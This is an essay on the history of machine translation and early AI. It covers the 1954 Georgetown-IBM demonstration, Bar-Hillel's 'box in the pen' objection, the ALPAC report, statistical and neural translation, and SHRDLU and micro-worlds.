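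The best-known example was the stem *ugl-*, which could mean "coal" or "angle". It had the code 121, so the program looked at what came next. In *ugla*, "of an angle", the ending *-a* had the code 222, so the program chose the second meaning, "angle". In *uglya*, "of coal", the ending *-ya* had the code 221, which selected the first.

The program then processed the ending *-a* of *ugla*, which had the first code 131 and the English equivalent "of". It looked back for 23, did not find it, and moved "of" in front of "angle". This produced "of angle", as in "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius".

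The program interpreted *ugl-* without using any context outside the word, although Newsweek (1954) reported that Garvin had worked out "rules of context and syntax" to do this. Hutchins points out that Russian has two separate words, *ugol* for "angle" and *ugol'* for "coal", which take different endings. The ambiguity arose because the designers had separated the endings from the stems, and the program resolved it by checking the endings.

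### When the ending leaves two meanings open

After "about", the Russian words for "angle" and "coal" can both be written *uglye* in Georgetown's spelling. Garvin's dictionary gave *-ye* the code 221, so the program would always have translated *uglye* as "coal", even when "angle" was correct.

The program would have needed a clue from outside the word to do better. "Radius" nearby suggests an angle, while "ore" suggests coal. Someone would have had to list such clues, let the program search further than the next word, and decide what it should do when clues conflict. Some sentences would contain no clue. A reader who saw "This chapter is about" followed by *uglye* would have to look at the rest of the book.

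In a few cases, the program could use a neighbouring word to choose between meanings. *Doma* can mean "at home" or "houses", and *stroyatsya* can mean "are constructed" or "line up". In the sentence *Doma stroyatsya yiz kyirpyicha*, each of these two words had a code that selected the right meaning of the other, and the program produced "Houses are constructed out of brick".

This worked because the two words stood next to each other. Suppose the same four words were reordered as *Doma yiz kyirpyicha stroyatsya*, "Brick houses are being built". Under the published rules, the program would look for 25 on the word after *doma*, which is now *yiz* ("out of"), fail to find it, and print "at home". At *stroyatsya*, it would look for 241 or 242 on the word for "brick" and find neither, and the rule does not specify what to print in that case.

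### What made the sentences easy

The sentences repeated a few patterns. Of the 65 that Hutchins lists, 47 use one of four verbs: prepare, obtain, produce or determine. In 35 of the 65, someone makes or extracts one thing from another, as in "Iron is obtained out of ore" and "They obtain copper out of ore". The codes that worked for iron needed little change for copper.

The list contains no questions, negatives, or sentences with more than one clause. The verbs are nearly always in the third person. Russian has no words for "a" and "the", so a translator has to work out where English needs them. The designers mostly chose sentences that didn't need them, or stored "the" as part of a noun's English equivalent.

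They also limited the program's choices. No word had more than two English equivalents, not even prepositions, which usually have many. A Russian noun ending can correspond to any of several English prepositions, but the dictionary listed only one for each ending, which the program either printed or left out. Garvin later wrote that he had picked whichever preposition seemed most frequent.

Macdonald reported that the test sentences stayed "within the vocabulary and the linguistic constructions planned for", so the test could not have revealed a gap in either. Sheridan based his programming assumptions on ten sentences and says that a larger sample confirmed those assumptions. This was a sensible check on the program, but he does not say that anyone outside the project supplied the sentences.

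Some of the codes fit individual sentences so closely that they would give wrong results in others. The verb *yavlyayetsya* had the equivalents "appears" and "constitutes". In "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning", the program chose "appears" because Garvin had given the entry for *Vladimir* the code 241 to suit that sentence. Given the Russian for "Vladimir is an important factor", it would have printed "Vladimir appears an important factor".

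Hutchins separates the chemistry sentences from the rest. With a larger dictionary, the program could have translated many other chemistry sentences with the same patterns, so it had a small general method for these. Garvin had designed the codes for the non-chemistry sentences specifically for the demonstration, and there was no prospect of widening the program's general coverage by adding dictionary entries. Newspapers mostly printed the non-chemistry sentences because their readers could judge them more easily, so readers mainly saw the examples that revealed least about whether the method would extend to new sentences.

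Hutchins does not consider the demonstration a fraud, since the program ran and produced its translations by following its rules. But it covered an easy part of translation, so its success was very little evidence that the method would extend to ordinary Russian. It was better evidence that a 1954 computer could store a dictionary, split words and carry out conditional instructions on text. This had been in some doubt, and Ubell (1954) reports in *It's all done by machine* that random errors shut the machine down twice even during the demonstration.

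### Five years and a hundred rules

In the press release, Dostert predicted that in "five, perhaps three years" electronic translation might well be achieved in "important functional areas of several languages". The prediction was more cautious than it sounds, since, according to IBM, he expected researchers to begin with a separate dictionary for each technical field, where most words have one specialised meaning, and to move on to everyday language as they gained experience.

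According to Ubell, Dostert also estimated that 20,000 words would need 100 rules, or one for every 200 words. The demonstration had used six rules for 250 entries, or one for about every 42. At that rate, 20,000 words would need 480 rules, so Dostert was assuming that each rule would cover nearly five times as many words as in the demonstration.

This has some merit, because new words often behave like old ones. Adding "zinc" to a dictionary that already contains "copper" should not require a new rule, so the number of words per rule ought to rise as the dictionary grows. But IBM stated that the linguists had chosen these six rules because they had a broader effect than any others they had studied. The next 94 rules would then be narrower on average, and a large vocabulary also brings in constructions that a small one can avoid. The researchers could have begun to test which effect was stronger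 by doubling the dictionary and counting the extra rules, but none of the accounts from the time mentions such a test.

The number of rules was a poor measure of the work, because a rule such as "look back for 241 or 242" contains almost no information about Russian. That information was in the codes Garvin had to assign to individual entries, and these codes could conflict. If someone added *dom* ("house"), it would need 241 before *stroyitsya* to produce "is constructed", because 242 would produce "lines up". Before *yavlyayetsya*, it would need 242 to produce "constitutes". Each entry had room for only one such code, so one of the two sentences would be mistranslated.

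A new rule and a new pair of codes would fix this case, but the next verb with two meanings might require dividing the nouns differently, with another pair of codes. This is a specific reason to doubt the estimate, and anyone could have found it in 1954 by trying to add words.

Accounts also differed on what the hundred rules would cover. The press release described them as rules for scientific and technical literature and gave no vocabulary size, while Macdonald reported that they might be enough for any Russian sentence. Hutchins remarks that nobody knows how confident Dostert was in such guesses, which he may have made in answer to journalists' questions.

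The reporting focused on how many words the machine could store. Plumb (1954), in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, a front-page *New York Times* story, saw "no foreseeable limits" to the number. He put the computer's capacity at about a million five-letter words, compared with 600,000 entries in the largest Webster's dictionary. But the difficulty was choosing among the meanings of words. Extra storage does not help with that, and a larger dictionary makes the choice harder because it contains more words with several meanings.

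### Kitty Hawk and the cautions of the time

Dostert called the demonstration "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the site of the Wright brothers' first powered flight in 1903. He also said it was not yet possible to put a Russian book in at one end and get an English book out at the other. According to Ornstein's article *Mechanical Translation* (*Science*, 1955), Dostert used the comparison repeatedly to restrain people who were praising the results too highly.

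The comparison implied only modest progress, but Dreyfus's objection to talk of first steps still applied to it. Later aeroplanes developed from machines like the Wrights', whereas the demonstration had hardly tested whether a translator would develop from Garvin's codes. Dostert was less modest a year later, when he claimed that the experiment had produced "spontaneous, authentic, and clear translation" and that nobody had needed to edit the text before or after. That was true of the chosen sentences, but Hutchins finds little basis for it as a general claim.

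Enthusiasm and caution sometimes appeared in the same newspaper within days. In the *Christian Science Monitor* report *Robot translates nimbly*, Kenny (1954) passed on the expectation that machines would translate all languages equally well within a few years. Two days later, the paper's editorial pointed out that the demonstration's 250 words were far from the several hundred thousand in a language, and raised the possibility that the translations would sometimes be stiff.

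Another editorial, the New York Herald Tribune's *Electronic Linguistics* (1954), gave the machine an "A" for grammar. Mario Pei replied in a letter, *A Word on Languages* (1954), complaining that people were praising a gadget for translating "very, very simple sentences of half a dozen words". This described most of the chemistry sentences accurately.

Macdonald warned in February 1954 that a vast amount of work remained. Ornstein wrote in 1955 that the publicity had made the problem look largely solved when it was not, and that an acceptable machine translation of a Russian scientific book was still a long way off. But he repeated Dostert's figure of 100 rules for 20,000 words without questioning it. Both writers saw that the program was small but did not ask whether its coding could be extended, although both printed the rules and a worked example that would have let a reader start to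 check.

### What happened to the method

The demonstration attracted funding. The Central Intelligence Agency, whose director was a friend of Dostert's, paid for a full-scale project at Georgetown, starting with about $400,000 over three years. More than twenty researchers joined the project, and new groups began work elsewhere in the United States and in Europe. If Dostert mainly wanted people to take machine translation seriously enough to fund it, his small experiment was a good choice.

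The new Georgetown team examined the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it. Its members disagreed about what to do instead, and by 1957 they had divided into four groups with different methods. The method the project eventually adopted analysed each sentence at several levels, from the forms of words to the structure of phrases. The team's decision to abandon the original method is strong evidence that it did not extend to the larger problem, because the team worked at the same university, had money to continue, and had good reason to build on a famous success.

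The ALPAC report, a 1966 review for the US government, compared the translations from the 1954 demonstration with the output of later Georgetown systems and found the later output worse. Hutchins criticises the comparison because the 1954 program handled only a small range of sentences designed for it, while the later systems had to translate ordinary texts.

A Soviet project that followed reports of the demonstration suggests that the small vocabulary was not the main obstacle. By 1956, a group in Moscow had a prototype for translating English into Russian that also had a fairly small dictionary, with 952 English words. It chose meanings through yes-or-no questions about neighbouring words. But its designers recorded whether each word was a noun, verb or adjective, and they kept the grammar rules separate from the dictionary, so a new noun could use the existing rules for nouns. Hutchins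 judges that this design made the system easy to expand to other subjects, though this does not mean it translated them well.

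## Bar-Hillel's objection and what later translation systems showed

Bar-Hillel estimated that in 1952 he was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his working time on machine translation. By the end of 1958, the equivalent of 200 to 250 people worked on it full-time. He visited almost all the major American groups that autumn and published his assessment in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960).

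Bar-Hillel accepted that researchers had made quick progress at first, and that an expert reader could often make good use of the output. Many researchers had come to feel that a working system was close, but he thought this was an illusion. He wrote that the problems they had solved were "many but just the simplest ones", and that the few that remained were very hard.

Bar-Hillel criticized the goal of what he called *fully automatic high quality translation*, in which a program works without human help and translates as well as an average qualified translator. He offered to find printed Russian sentences that any group's program would turn into gibberish or, worse, into sensible English with the wrong meaning.

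### The box and the pen

Bar-Hillel gave his reasons in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). In his example, a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." If "pen" can mean only a writing instrument or a playpen, a French translator has to choose between *stylo* and *parc*. Anyone who knows English picks the playpen at once, but Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do so.

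In a 1949 memorandum that started much of the research, the American mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested that enough words on either side would settle the meaning of any word. Bar-Hillel answered that the surrounding words are enough only for intelligent readers. They choose the playpen because they know that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. The passage does not mention these sizes, and the rest of the book probably wouldn't either, since its author could assume that every reader knew them.

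Neighbouring words can also mislead. Some researchers hoped to use a thesaurus to choose the meaning that fitted the subject of the nearby words. This method correctly chooses a writing pen in "The pen was in the inkstand", because an inkstand has to do with writing, but it wrongly chooses the same meaning in "The inkstand was in the pen". The two sentences contain the same words, so a program has to use their order to tell them apart, which helps only if it knows which objects fit inside which. Macklovitch (1995) adds that a stored list of sizes would not be enough, because the program would also have to reason about them.

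Working out the grammar of a phrase can require background knowledge in the same way. In *The Future of Machine Translation* (1962), Bar-Hillel gave the example "slow neutrons and protons", in which "slow" may or may not apply to the protons. A physicist can usually tell which the author meant, but a program can't determine this from the grammar alone.

When Bar-Hillel put the argument to colleagues, they first asked why the machine couldn't be given this knowledge. He called the idea of a machine with a universal encyclopaedia "utterly chimerical". People know infinitely many facts, he argued. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them, and nobody had seriously proposed a way to make a machine draw the same inferences in the same circumstances.

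I think this is the weakest part of his case. The chair example shows that nobody needs to store the infinite list, since a program that can compare numbers can derive all of it from one fact. The hard part is getting a program to draw the relevant inference at the right moment. On that point, his evidence was that no proposal existed in 1960. That is a good reason to expect no solution soon, but it does not show that a solution is unimaginable.

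Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and accepted that a whole scientific article might contain none. His practical conclusion requires only that they sometimes occur, because if a program cannot tell which sentences it has mistranslated, someone has to check every sentence.

### The 80% fallacy

He also made a quantitative argument that does not depend on unusual sentences. If eight words of a twenty-word Russian sentence have one English equivalent, ten have two, and two have six, the sentence has $2^{10} \times 6^2 = 36{,}864$ possible renderings, in line with his figure of a few tens of thousands. If a program then uses grammar and neighbouring words to settle most of the choices, leaving four words with three equivalents each, $3^4 = 81$ renderings remain, or "some eighty" as he put it.

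The program has eliminated 99.8% of the renderings, which makes the job look closer to finished than it is. The number of undecided words has fallen only from twelve to four, and someone who guessed at those four would get the whole sentence right one time in 81. Picking out one rendering would have taken about 15 yes-or-no questions at the start and would still take about 6, so roughly 40% of the information is missing.

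Grammar and neighbouring words could not settle the four remaining words, so these are probably harder than the others. Bar-Hillel borrowed the name "80% fallacy" for the belief that the last fifth of such a job takes a quarter as much effort as the first four fifths. He thought it would take many times that effort, and that a few per cent would always remain out of reach. The arithmetic supports his warning about effort but not his claim about the last few per cent, which rests on the pen argument.

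Some groups proposed to accept the gap and write programs that would print the most frequent equivalent of an unresolved word, or apply rules that were right most of the time. The result would be smooth English that was "95%" correct. Bar-Hillel considered this dangerous because smooth output gives a reader few signs that a sentence is wrong. He preferred a program that printed several equivalents and let a human editor choose.

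A program that gets 95% of its choices right can also still make errors in many sentences. If each sentence requires twelve independent choices, the program gets all twelve right in only $0.95^{12}$, or 54%, of sentences. To get 95% of sentences completely right, it would need to make each choice correctly about 99.6% of the time. Real choices are not fully independent. A program that recognises a text as chemistry will tend to get several words right together, so the share of perfect sentences would be somewhat higher than 54%.

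### A much larger dictionary

Meanwhile, the US Air Force was testing how much a larger lookup table could do. Shiner (1958), in *The USAF Automatic Language Translator, Mark I*, explained that after several years of looking at different equipment, the Air Force had chosen a mechanised dictionary that could hold every word of the foreign language. Engineers could add circuits for grammar and meaning later. The dictionary was a spinning disc covered in microscopic marks, which the machine read with light.

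*The Photoscopic Language Translator* (Macdonald, 1960) reports that the machine had been translating the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* into rough English since June 1959. It had about 55,000 word stems, or half a million words with endings. A later version went into regular use in 1964 at the Foreign Technology Division, the unit at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio that studied Soviet science. Its dictionary had about 170,000 entries, nearly 700 times as many as the 1954 demonstration.

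Gilbert King of IBM led the design. Entries could be pairs or triplets of words, and the machine always took the longest match. It could also pass a clue from one word to the next. For instance, "coping" can be a verb or the top course of a wall. When the machine looked up "shall be" in "I shall be coping with", it added "a-" before the next word and searched for "a-coping", an entry that contained only the verb. This did much the same job as the codes in the 1954 program, but with far more entries.

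*Functions Required of a Translation System* (King, 1960) listed what such a system had to do and how far each part had got. The memory was in operation, the word list was "adequate and growing", and spelling was solved. King described automatic parsing (working out the grammar of a whole sentence) as "not yet completely formulated". For choosing words by meaning he wrote "problem not yet formulated", and for pronouns "Unsolvable (?)". The list fits Bar-Hillel's description well, since the items King had solved were mostly those that required no understanding of the text.

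King knew this and did not think it mattered much. He wanted output that conveyed enough information to attract readers, and he gave meaning a low priority because readers can fill gaps themselves. His samples include "Who not know magnetic sound recorder?", which is clear enough. He cited an old estimate that adjacent words resolve 85% of difficulties, and his own results seemed to confirm it. At that rate, a sentence with twelve independent choices would be entirely correct about 14% of the time.

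Some of the machine's later errors involved problems much easier than Bar-Hillel's. In an article on space biology, it wrote "cages of different fabrics in culture" where the Russian meant cells of different tissues. The Russian word for "cell" also means "cage", and the word for "tissue" also means "fabric". A special dictionary for biology would have corrected this without any reasoning about sizes. The larger table let the machine attempt almost any Russian text but gave it no reliable way to choose between meanings.

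### The ALPAC report

The biology sample comes from the 1966 report of the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). The government agencies that funded the research had asked the committee to review it. John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired the committee, and two of its members had formerly worked on machine translation.

The committee used a test in which people read Russian documents in three English versions: a human translation, the Air Force machine's raw output, and the same output after a human editor corrected it. The table shows how readers of the machine versions did compared with readers of the human translation.

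| Subject and version | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, edited output | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, edited output | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

These figures partly support King, because people learned a good deal from the raw output. But the Air Force was paying $36 per 1,000 Russian words for edited machine translation, against $33 for outside contractors. The government's Joint Publications Research Service charged $16 per 1,000 English words for translations that experts judged better. Machine translation was also slower, taking 109 days for an average document, mainly because of editing, production and queues, which a faster dictionary could do little to shorten.

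Bar-Hillel had made a rough calculation of this kind in 1962. Suppose a hundred scientists read one translated page. A human translator needs up to two hours to produce it, and each scientist then reads it in six minutes. If a machine translation takes each of them twelve minutes to read, it saves up to two hours of translating but adds ten hours of reading, because the readers have to do the last part of the problem themselves.

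ALPAC concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that none was likely soon. It defined machine translation as work done without human editing, so the edited output did not count. It also found no shortage of translators. The Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The committee advised the government to pay for better aids for human translators and for basic research on language, but not for machine translation itself.

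In *ALPAC*, Hutchins (1996) writes that the ALPAC report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for some twenty years, but that people exaggerate its effect in some respects. Projects at Washington, Michigan and Harvard had already finished, Georgetown had received no money since 1963, and groups at Wayne State University and the University of Texas continued into the 1970s. He also thinks the report's total of $20 million spent in ten years is too high, and that American research may have received closer to $12 or $13 million.

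### Objections to the report

Josselson's *Automatic Translation of Languages Since 1960* (1971) collected the complaints about the report. Friedrich Krollmann, who directed the German armed forces' translation service, pointed out that only six of the report's 124 pages dealt with the state of machine translation, and more than half of that section was sample output. He and others objected that the samples were from 1964 and that newer output was better. Krollmann also argued that people used machine translation to get the essential information from a text, so it was wrong to judge it against a full human translation. A Soviet reviewer thought the findings might suit American conditions but did not apply to the Soviet Union.

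Zbigniew Pankowicz of the Rome Air Development Center went further and accused the committee of being hostile, distorting costs and concealing favourable evidence. His employer had paid for much of King's work, so he was not a neutral critic. But the record supports him on at least one point. ALPAC reported an experiment in which 22 translators edited machine output. Eight found it harder than translating, eight found it easier, and six saw no difference. Hutchins notes that the report's main text instead quotes at length one translator who had found editing a waste of time.

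Most of these objections concern whether the government should have kept funding the work. Several are fair, but they are little evidence that dictionary lookup was progressing toward good translation. Josselson, who wanted the work to continue, accepted that fully automatic high quality translation was exceedingly difficult if not impossible. He recommended small technical fields instead, and cited a Moscow system that translated American patents. Such a system can serve someone who only needs to read patents, whether or not its method extends to novels.

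ALPAC approved of one use of the stored dictionaries. The German service gave translators a list of the technical terms in the text they were translating, with their German equivalents. Translators without the list, who had ordinary dictionaries and could consult experts, took 66% longer on average. Those with it also made a third fewer errors. From 1965 a computer produced the lists. In Luxembourg, another computer searched earlier translations for the sentences most like the one a translator was struggling with. This was reuse in the sense defined earlier. Lookup supplied the vocabulary, and a person decided what the sentence meant.

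### Lookup tables learned from data

Bar-Hillel had warned that a machine should never choose a translation by itself for "purely frequential reasons". Around 1990, Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM built a system that chose translations almost entirely on that basis. They described it in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (1990) and set out the mathematics in a longer paper in 1993. They used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French, instead of writing a dictionary or rules of grammar.

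For a French sentence $f$, the program looks for the English sentence $e$ that makes this product as large as possible:

$$P(e)\,P(f \mid e)$$

$P(e)$ is the probability that someone would write the English sentence. The program estimates it from how often short sequences of words occur. $P(f \mid e)$ is the probability of the French sentence given the English one. To estimate that, the program has to work out which French words correspond to which English words, although nobody has marked them.

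Suppose the training text consists of two pairs, *the house* / *la maison* and *the flower* / *la fleur*. At first the program treats every match within a pair as equally likely, so it credits half of *maison* to *the* and half to *house*. When it adds up the credits, *maison* has a quarter of the total for *the*, which has appeared with three French words, and half of the total for *house*, which has appeared with only two. On the next pass, the program credits two thirds of *maison* to *house* and one third to *the*. Further passes strengthen the right match. In the 1993 paper, Brown and colleagues applied methods of this kind to nearly 1.8 million pairs of sentences.

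The early results were modest. In one experiment in the 1990 paper, the program had a vocabulary of only 1,000 English words and translated just under half of 73 test sentences acceptably. However, the program had not seen these sentences before, and the researchers could improve it by adding text instead of writing new codes.

Later systems stored phrases as well as words in a *phrase table*, a lookup table with a probability for each entry. Philipp Koehn, Franz Och and Daniel Marcu found in 2003 that phrases of up to three words gave most of the benefit. Google's public translation service relied on phrase tables for about a decade. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google defended this approach, arguing that memorisation is a good policy when there is a great deal of training data, and that simple models with more data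 beat elaborate models with less.

Lookup did eventually produce useful translations of ordinary text, which complicates the verdict on the 1954 method. I would call this reuse rather than extension, because the statistical systems kept the idea of retrieving stored equivalents but replaced the hand coding, which had failed to scale. A phrase table can store conflicting combinations and weigh them against each other, so a new entry need not break an old one, whereas a new entry in the 1954 codes could. This approach required millions of sentences that people had already translated, and the 1954 demonstration had not tested whether a system could learn from them.

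Phrase tables did not resolve Bar-Hillel's objection, though. If a system's longest useful entry is "in the pen", it translates those words the same way whether the pen contains a toy box or ink, using whichever meaning was more common in its training text.

### Neural translation and the pen

From about 2014, researchers trained neural networks to translate whole sentences. These systems represent each word as a list of numbers, which they adjust according to the other words in the text. The numbers for "pen" can therefore differ depending on whether the nearby words are "toy" and "box" or "ink". In 2016 Google reported that its neural system made 60% fewer errors on average than its phrase-based one. The test used isolated simple sentences, so it showed a large improvement on the easier part of the problem.

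Two years later, a Microsoft group claimed to have matched professional translators on Chinese news. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk then asked professional translators to compare the machine and human translations. The raters preferred the human ones more strongly when they saw whole documents than when they saw single sentences. A translated sentence can look right on its own even when the rest of the article shows that it is wrong.

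Words with several meanings remained a weak point. In 2022, Niccolò Campolungo and colleagues published DiBiMT, a test made of sentences in which a word has one of its less common meanings. They found that translation systems, including commercial ones, often chose the more common meaning, which is the mistake Bar-Hillel would have predicted for his own sentence. A year later, Vivek Iyer and colleagues gave ambiguous sentences to large language models. With suitable examples or extra training, the models equalled or beat leading translation systems in four of the five language directions tested.

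Chatbots built on recent language models can usually translate "The box was in the pen" correctly and explain why the pen must be a playpen. This alone is poor evidence that they can do the reasoning, because textbooks have discussed the sentence for decades and the answer is probably in the models' training data. New sentences that need the same reasoning are a better test. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a set of them in 2011. In one, a trophy does not fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase, and a French translator has to change *il* to *elle*.

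The best program in a 2016 competition on such problems got 58% right, only a little better than guessing. In 2020 GPT-3 got about 88% of a set of 273 right. OpenAI found that about 45% of these overlapped with text the model had trained on, but the model did only slightly worse on the rest, so memorized answers do not explain most of the result.

These models learned to predict text without being given a table of sizes. People write about toys in playpens and ink in pens, so a model trained this way can learn which things go inside which. Bar-Hillel was right that the knowledge is missing from the text being translated, but his argument left out the possibility that a program might get it from a very large number of other texts.

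The annual WMT competition for machine translation shows how far systems have come and how the choice of test affects measured progress. The organisers subtitled their 2025 findings *Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets*. The best systems were making so few errors on ordinary passages that the results no longer separated them well. The organisers therefore chose more complex material and selected texts from it using a program that predicts which ones will be hard to translate. They collected output from 60 systems in 30 language pairs, and professional annotators marked the errors for about half of the pairs. Large language models were among the strongest systems.

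Selecting difficult texts makes the average score worse than it would be on a typical user's texts, so the score does not measure everyday quality. But the selection guards against a version of the 80% fallacy. As systems improve, their remaining errors become concentrated in fewer texts, and a random sample may include so few of those texts that the problem looks solved.

### What Bar-Hillel got right and wrong

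Bar-Hillel was right that the methods of the 1950s would not extend to good translation. Even after the Air Force enlarged the dictionary several hundredfold, the translations still needed an editor. He was also right about the reason, which is that choosing between meanings requires knowledge of the world. He correctly predicted that the remaining part would take far more effort than the first. The IBM papers appeared roughly thirty years later, and it was more than fifty years before systems could handle sentences like his with any reliability.

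Bar-Hillel was wrong that no imaginable program could do it, and he had already imagined one himself. Bar-Hillel (1953) wrote that fully automatic, accurate translation would need storage for trillions of bits, programs that improved by learning, or some combination of the two. Training set the values of GPT-3's 175 billion adjustable numbers, which take up 2.8 trillion bits at 16 bits each. The match with his storage figure is partly luck, because a good translation network of 2017 needed only about 7 billion bits, but he had named the right kind of solution. Nirenburg (1995) quotes another passage in which he limited his doubts to machines without a "semantic organ" and added that this might change in the not too distant future.

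By 1962 Bar-Hillel was calling hopes for learning machines premature at best, which was reasonable given the computers and data of the time. In his 1960 appendix, he had mistakenly extended a well-supported claim about existing methods to every possible method.

Bar-Hillel withdrew part of his position in 1971, in a paper for an Air Force feasibility study. Lehmann and Stachowitz's *Feasibility Study on Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* reports that he now thought he had used "high quality" in too absolute a sense, and that quality depends on what the user needs. This weakens his practical conclusion more than it weakens the pen argument. A scientist who wants to know whether a Russian paper is worth reading may accept an occasional wrong word. Scientists at Euratom, the European atomic energy agency, had always chosen overnight machine translation when the alternative was a human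 translation within two weeks.

Lehmann and Stachowitz concluded that quality translation was achievable in the near future. They expected it to come from much fuller dictionaries and better accounts of grammar, and they were wrong about both when and how it would happen. Bar-Hillel could probably still make good on his 1960 offer, since a long enough search would find a printed sentence that any given current system mistranslates. But the same search would also find sentences mistranslated by an average qualified translator, which was the standard he had set.

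## Simplified worlds and expert systems in early AI

Bar-Hillel argued that a program cannot choose between meanings without information about the things words refer to. Around 1970, some AI researchers worked on subjects so small that a programmer could write down everything relevant. Two of the best-known programs of the period took this approach. Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU at MIT, which held conversations about toy blocks. A group at Stanford University developed MYCIN, which recommended antibiotics. Both programs worked well on the subjects their designers had chosen.

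### A conversation about blocks

Winograd's web page, *SHRDLU*, dates the program to 1968–70. A person typed English on a teletype, and the program typed replies and moved objects on a screen. Its world was a simulated table with five blocks, three pyramids, an open box and an arm. Each object had a shape, size, colour and position. One object could support or contain another, and the arm could pick things up and put them down.

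In his published conversation with the program, Winograd told it to pick up a big red block. It moved a green block off the top and picked up the red one. Later he asked how many blocks were not in the box, and it answered four. He then asked whether at least one of them was narrower than "the one which I told you to pick up".

The program took "them" to mean the four blocks it had just counted. It took "one" to mean a block, and turned the rest of the phrase into the condition that the user had earlier told it to pick up that block. Because it kept a record of the conversation and its own actions, it could search for a block that met this condition, and only the big red one did. It compared the widths and answered that the red cube was narrower.

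The program could do all this because its list of objects and relations was complete. The word "the" normally requires exactly one match, which a program can check if its list includes every object. When Winograd typed "Grasp the pyramid", three pyramids matched and nothing earlier in the conversation showed which one he meant, so the program replied that it didn't know. It could also count the blocks that were not in the box by going through the list. To count the things in a real kitchen that are not in the fridge, someone would first have to decide whether crumbs and door handles are things.

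SHRDLU also used the list to resolve grammatical ambiguity. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" can refer to a pyramid that is already on a block, or to a block that is already in the box. The program could look for a blue pyramid on a block and try the other reading if it found none. Winograd's thesis, *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (1971), describes combining grammar with the earlier conversation and general information about the world in this way. Bar-Hillel had said that translation programs lacked this ability, which SHRDLU had for a world of about ten objects.

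### Small worlds as idealisations

Minsky and Papert (1971), in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, called such simplified subjects *micro-worlds*. They accepted that almost every statement about a micro-world would be literally false of the real world, and compared this to physics. An engineer studying a machine might first assume that it has perfectly rigid parts and no friction. The equations give an absurd result, infinite resistance to disturbance at one frequency. The engineer keeps the model because experience suggests the real machine has a resonance near that frequency. A second model adds damping and is accurate near the resonance, though probably bad elsewhere.

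A block sliding down a frictionless slope at angle $\theta$ accelerates at $g\sin\theta$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. With friction, the formula becomes

$$a = g(\sin\theta - \mu\cos\theta)$$

where $\mu$ measures how rough the surfaces are. On a 30-degree slope with $\mu = 0.1$, the frictionless answer is 4.9 metres per second squared and the corrected one is 4.1. The idealisation is about a fifth too high, one extra term repairs it, and a physicist can tell in advance when that term will be small.

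A false model can be informative, but SHRDLU's world had no equivalent of $\mu$. Nobody could say how far an ordinary sentence was from a sentence about blocks, or which term to add. For example, Winograd told the program that he owned the blocks that were not red but owned nothing that supported a pyramid. When he asked whether he owned the box, it correctly answered no, because the box held a pyramid. But the program treated "own" only as a label on objects and had no information about buying, lending or stealing, so adding more blocks would not have brought it closer to the ordinary meaning of the word.

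Minsky and Papert knew that any six-year-old understood things such as owning, intending and preventing much better than their programs did. They planned to build many micro-worlds and learn how to "knit them together". They expected each new area to fill a new catalogue of facts, but had "no doubt" that eventually many new problems would need only a few more facts. Dostert had made a similar assumption about translation rules.

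In the 1979 edition of *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus replied that everyday situations are not built from such worlds. An engineer can study a spring separately and then add a damper, because the spring still obeys the same law. But someone who understands a shop already knows about people, money, promises and what people want things for. On his view, buying and giving are parts of a shared human world and make sense only to someone who already understands the whole.

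Dreyfus's notes for a later lecture (1998) include an example of why separate lists of facts are hard to join. Children's stories can depend on the rule that people don't want a present they already have. It isn't clear whether this rule belongs with facts about parties, household objects or gifts. The rule is also false for marbles and cookies, and these exceptions have exceptions, such as a child with too many marbles.

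According to the same notes, Minsky once thought common sense would take about 100,000 facts. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, the most sustained attempt to write common sense down by hand, began in 1984 and eventually stored over 20 million statements without producing a program with general common sense. This is good evidence that micro-worlds were much harder to extend than Minsky and Papert expected. It is weaker evidence for Dreyfus's claim that the approach was wrong in principle, since a better way of organising the facts might have worked.

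Winograd came to agree with much of the criticism. He and Fernando Flores argued in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986) that people understand language against a background that nobody can fully spell out for a program. In a 1991 interview for the Charles Babbage Institute, he said he had worked through SHRDLU's famous conversation line by line. He said the program would probably have handled a new question that closely resembled one in the conversation, but he had never tried to make it good enough for someone else to use. He described the pressure as being to produce a demonstration. So SHRDLU may not have covered even its own small world reliably.

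### Combinatorial explosion

A method that works in a small world can also fail in a large one because there are too many possibilities to check. If a program has ten options at each step towards a goal, there are 100,000 possible sequences of five steps and ten billion sequences of ten steps. In general, $n$ options at each of $r$ steps give $n^r$ sequences, and researchers call this growth the *combinatorial explosion*.

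If each step has ten options, a computer that checks a million sequences a second can check every five-step sequence in a tenth of a second. Checking every ten-step sequence takes nearly three hours, and checking every fifteen-step sequence would take about 32 years. A computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further in the same time.

The number of objects matters in the same way. "The pyramid on the block in the box" mentions three objects. A program that tried every combination would have 1,000 to check in a world of ten objects and a trillion in a world of 10,000. In a tiny world, a program can succeed by checking nearly everything, so its success doesn't show that it has a good way of deciding what to check. Minsky and Papert described this pattern in theorem-proving programs, which did a presentable job on a small, carefully chosen set of facts but ground to "an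 exponential stop" when researchers relaxed the restrictions.

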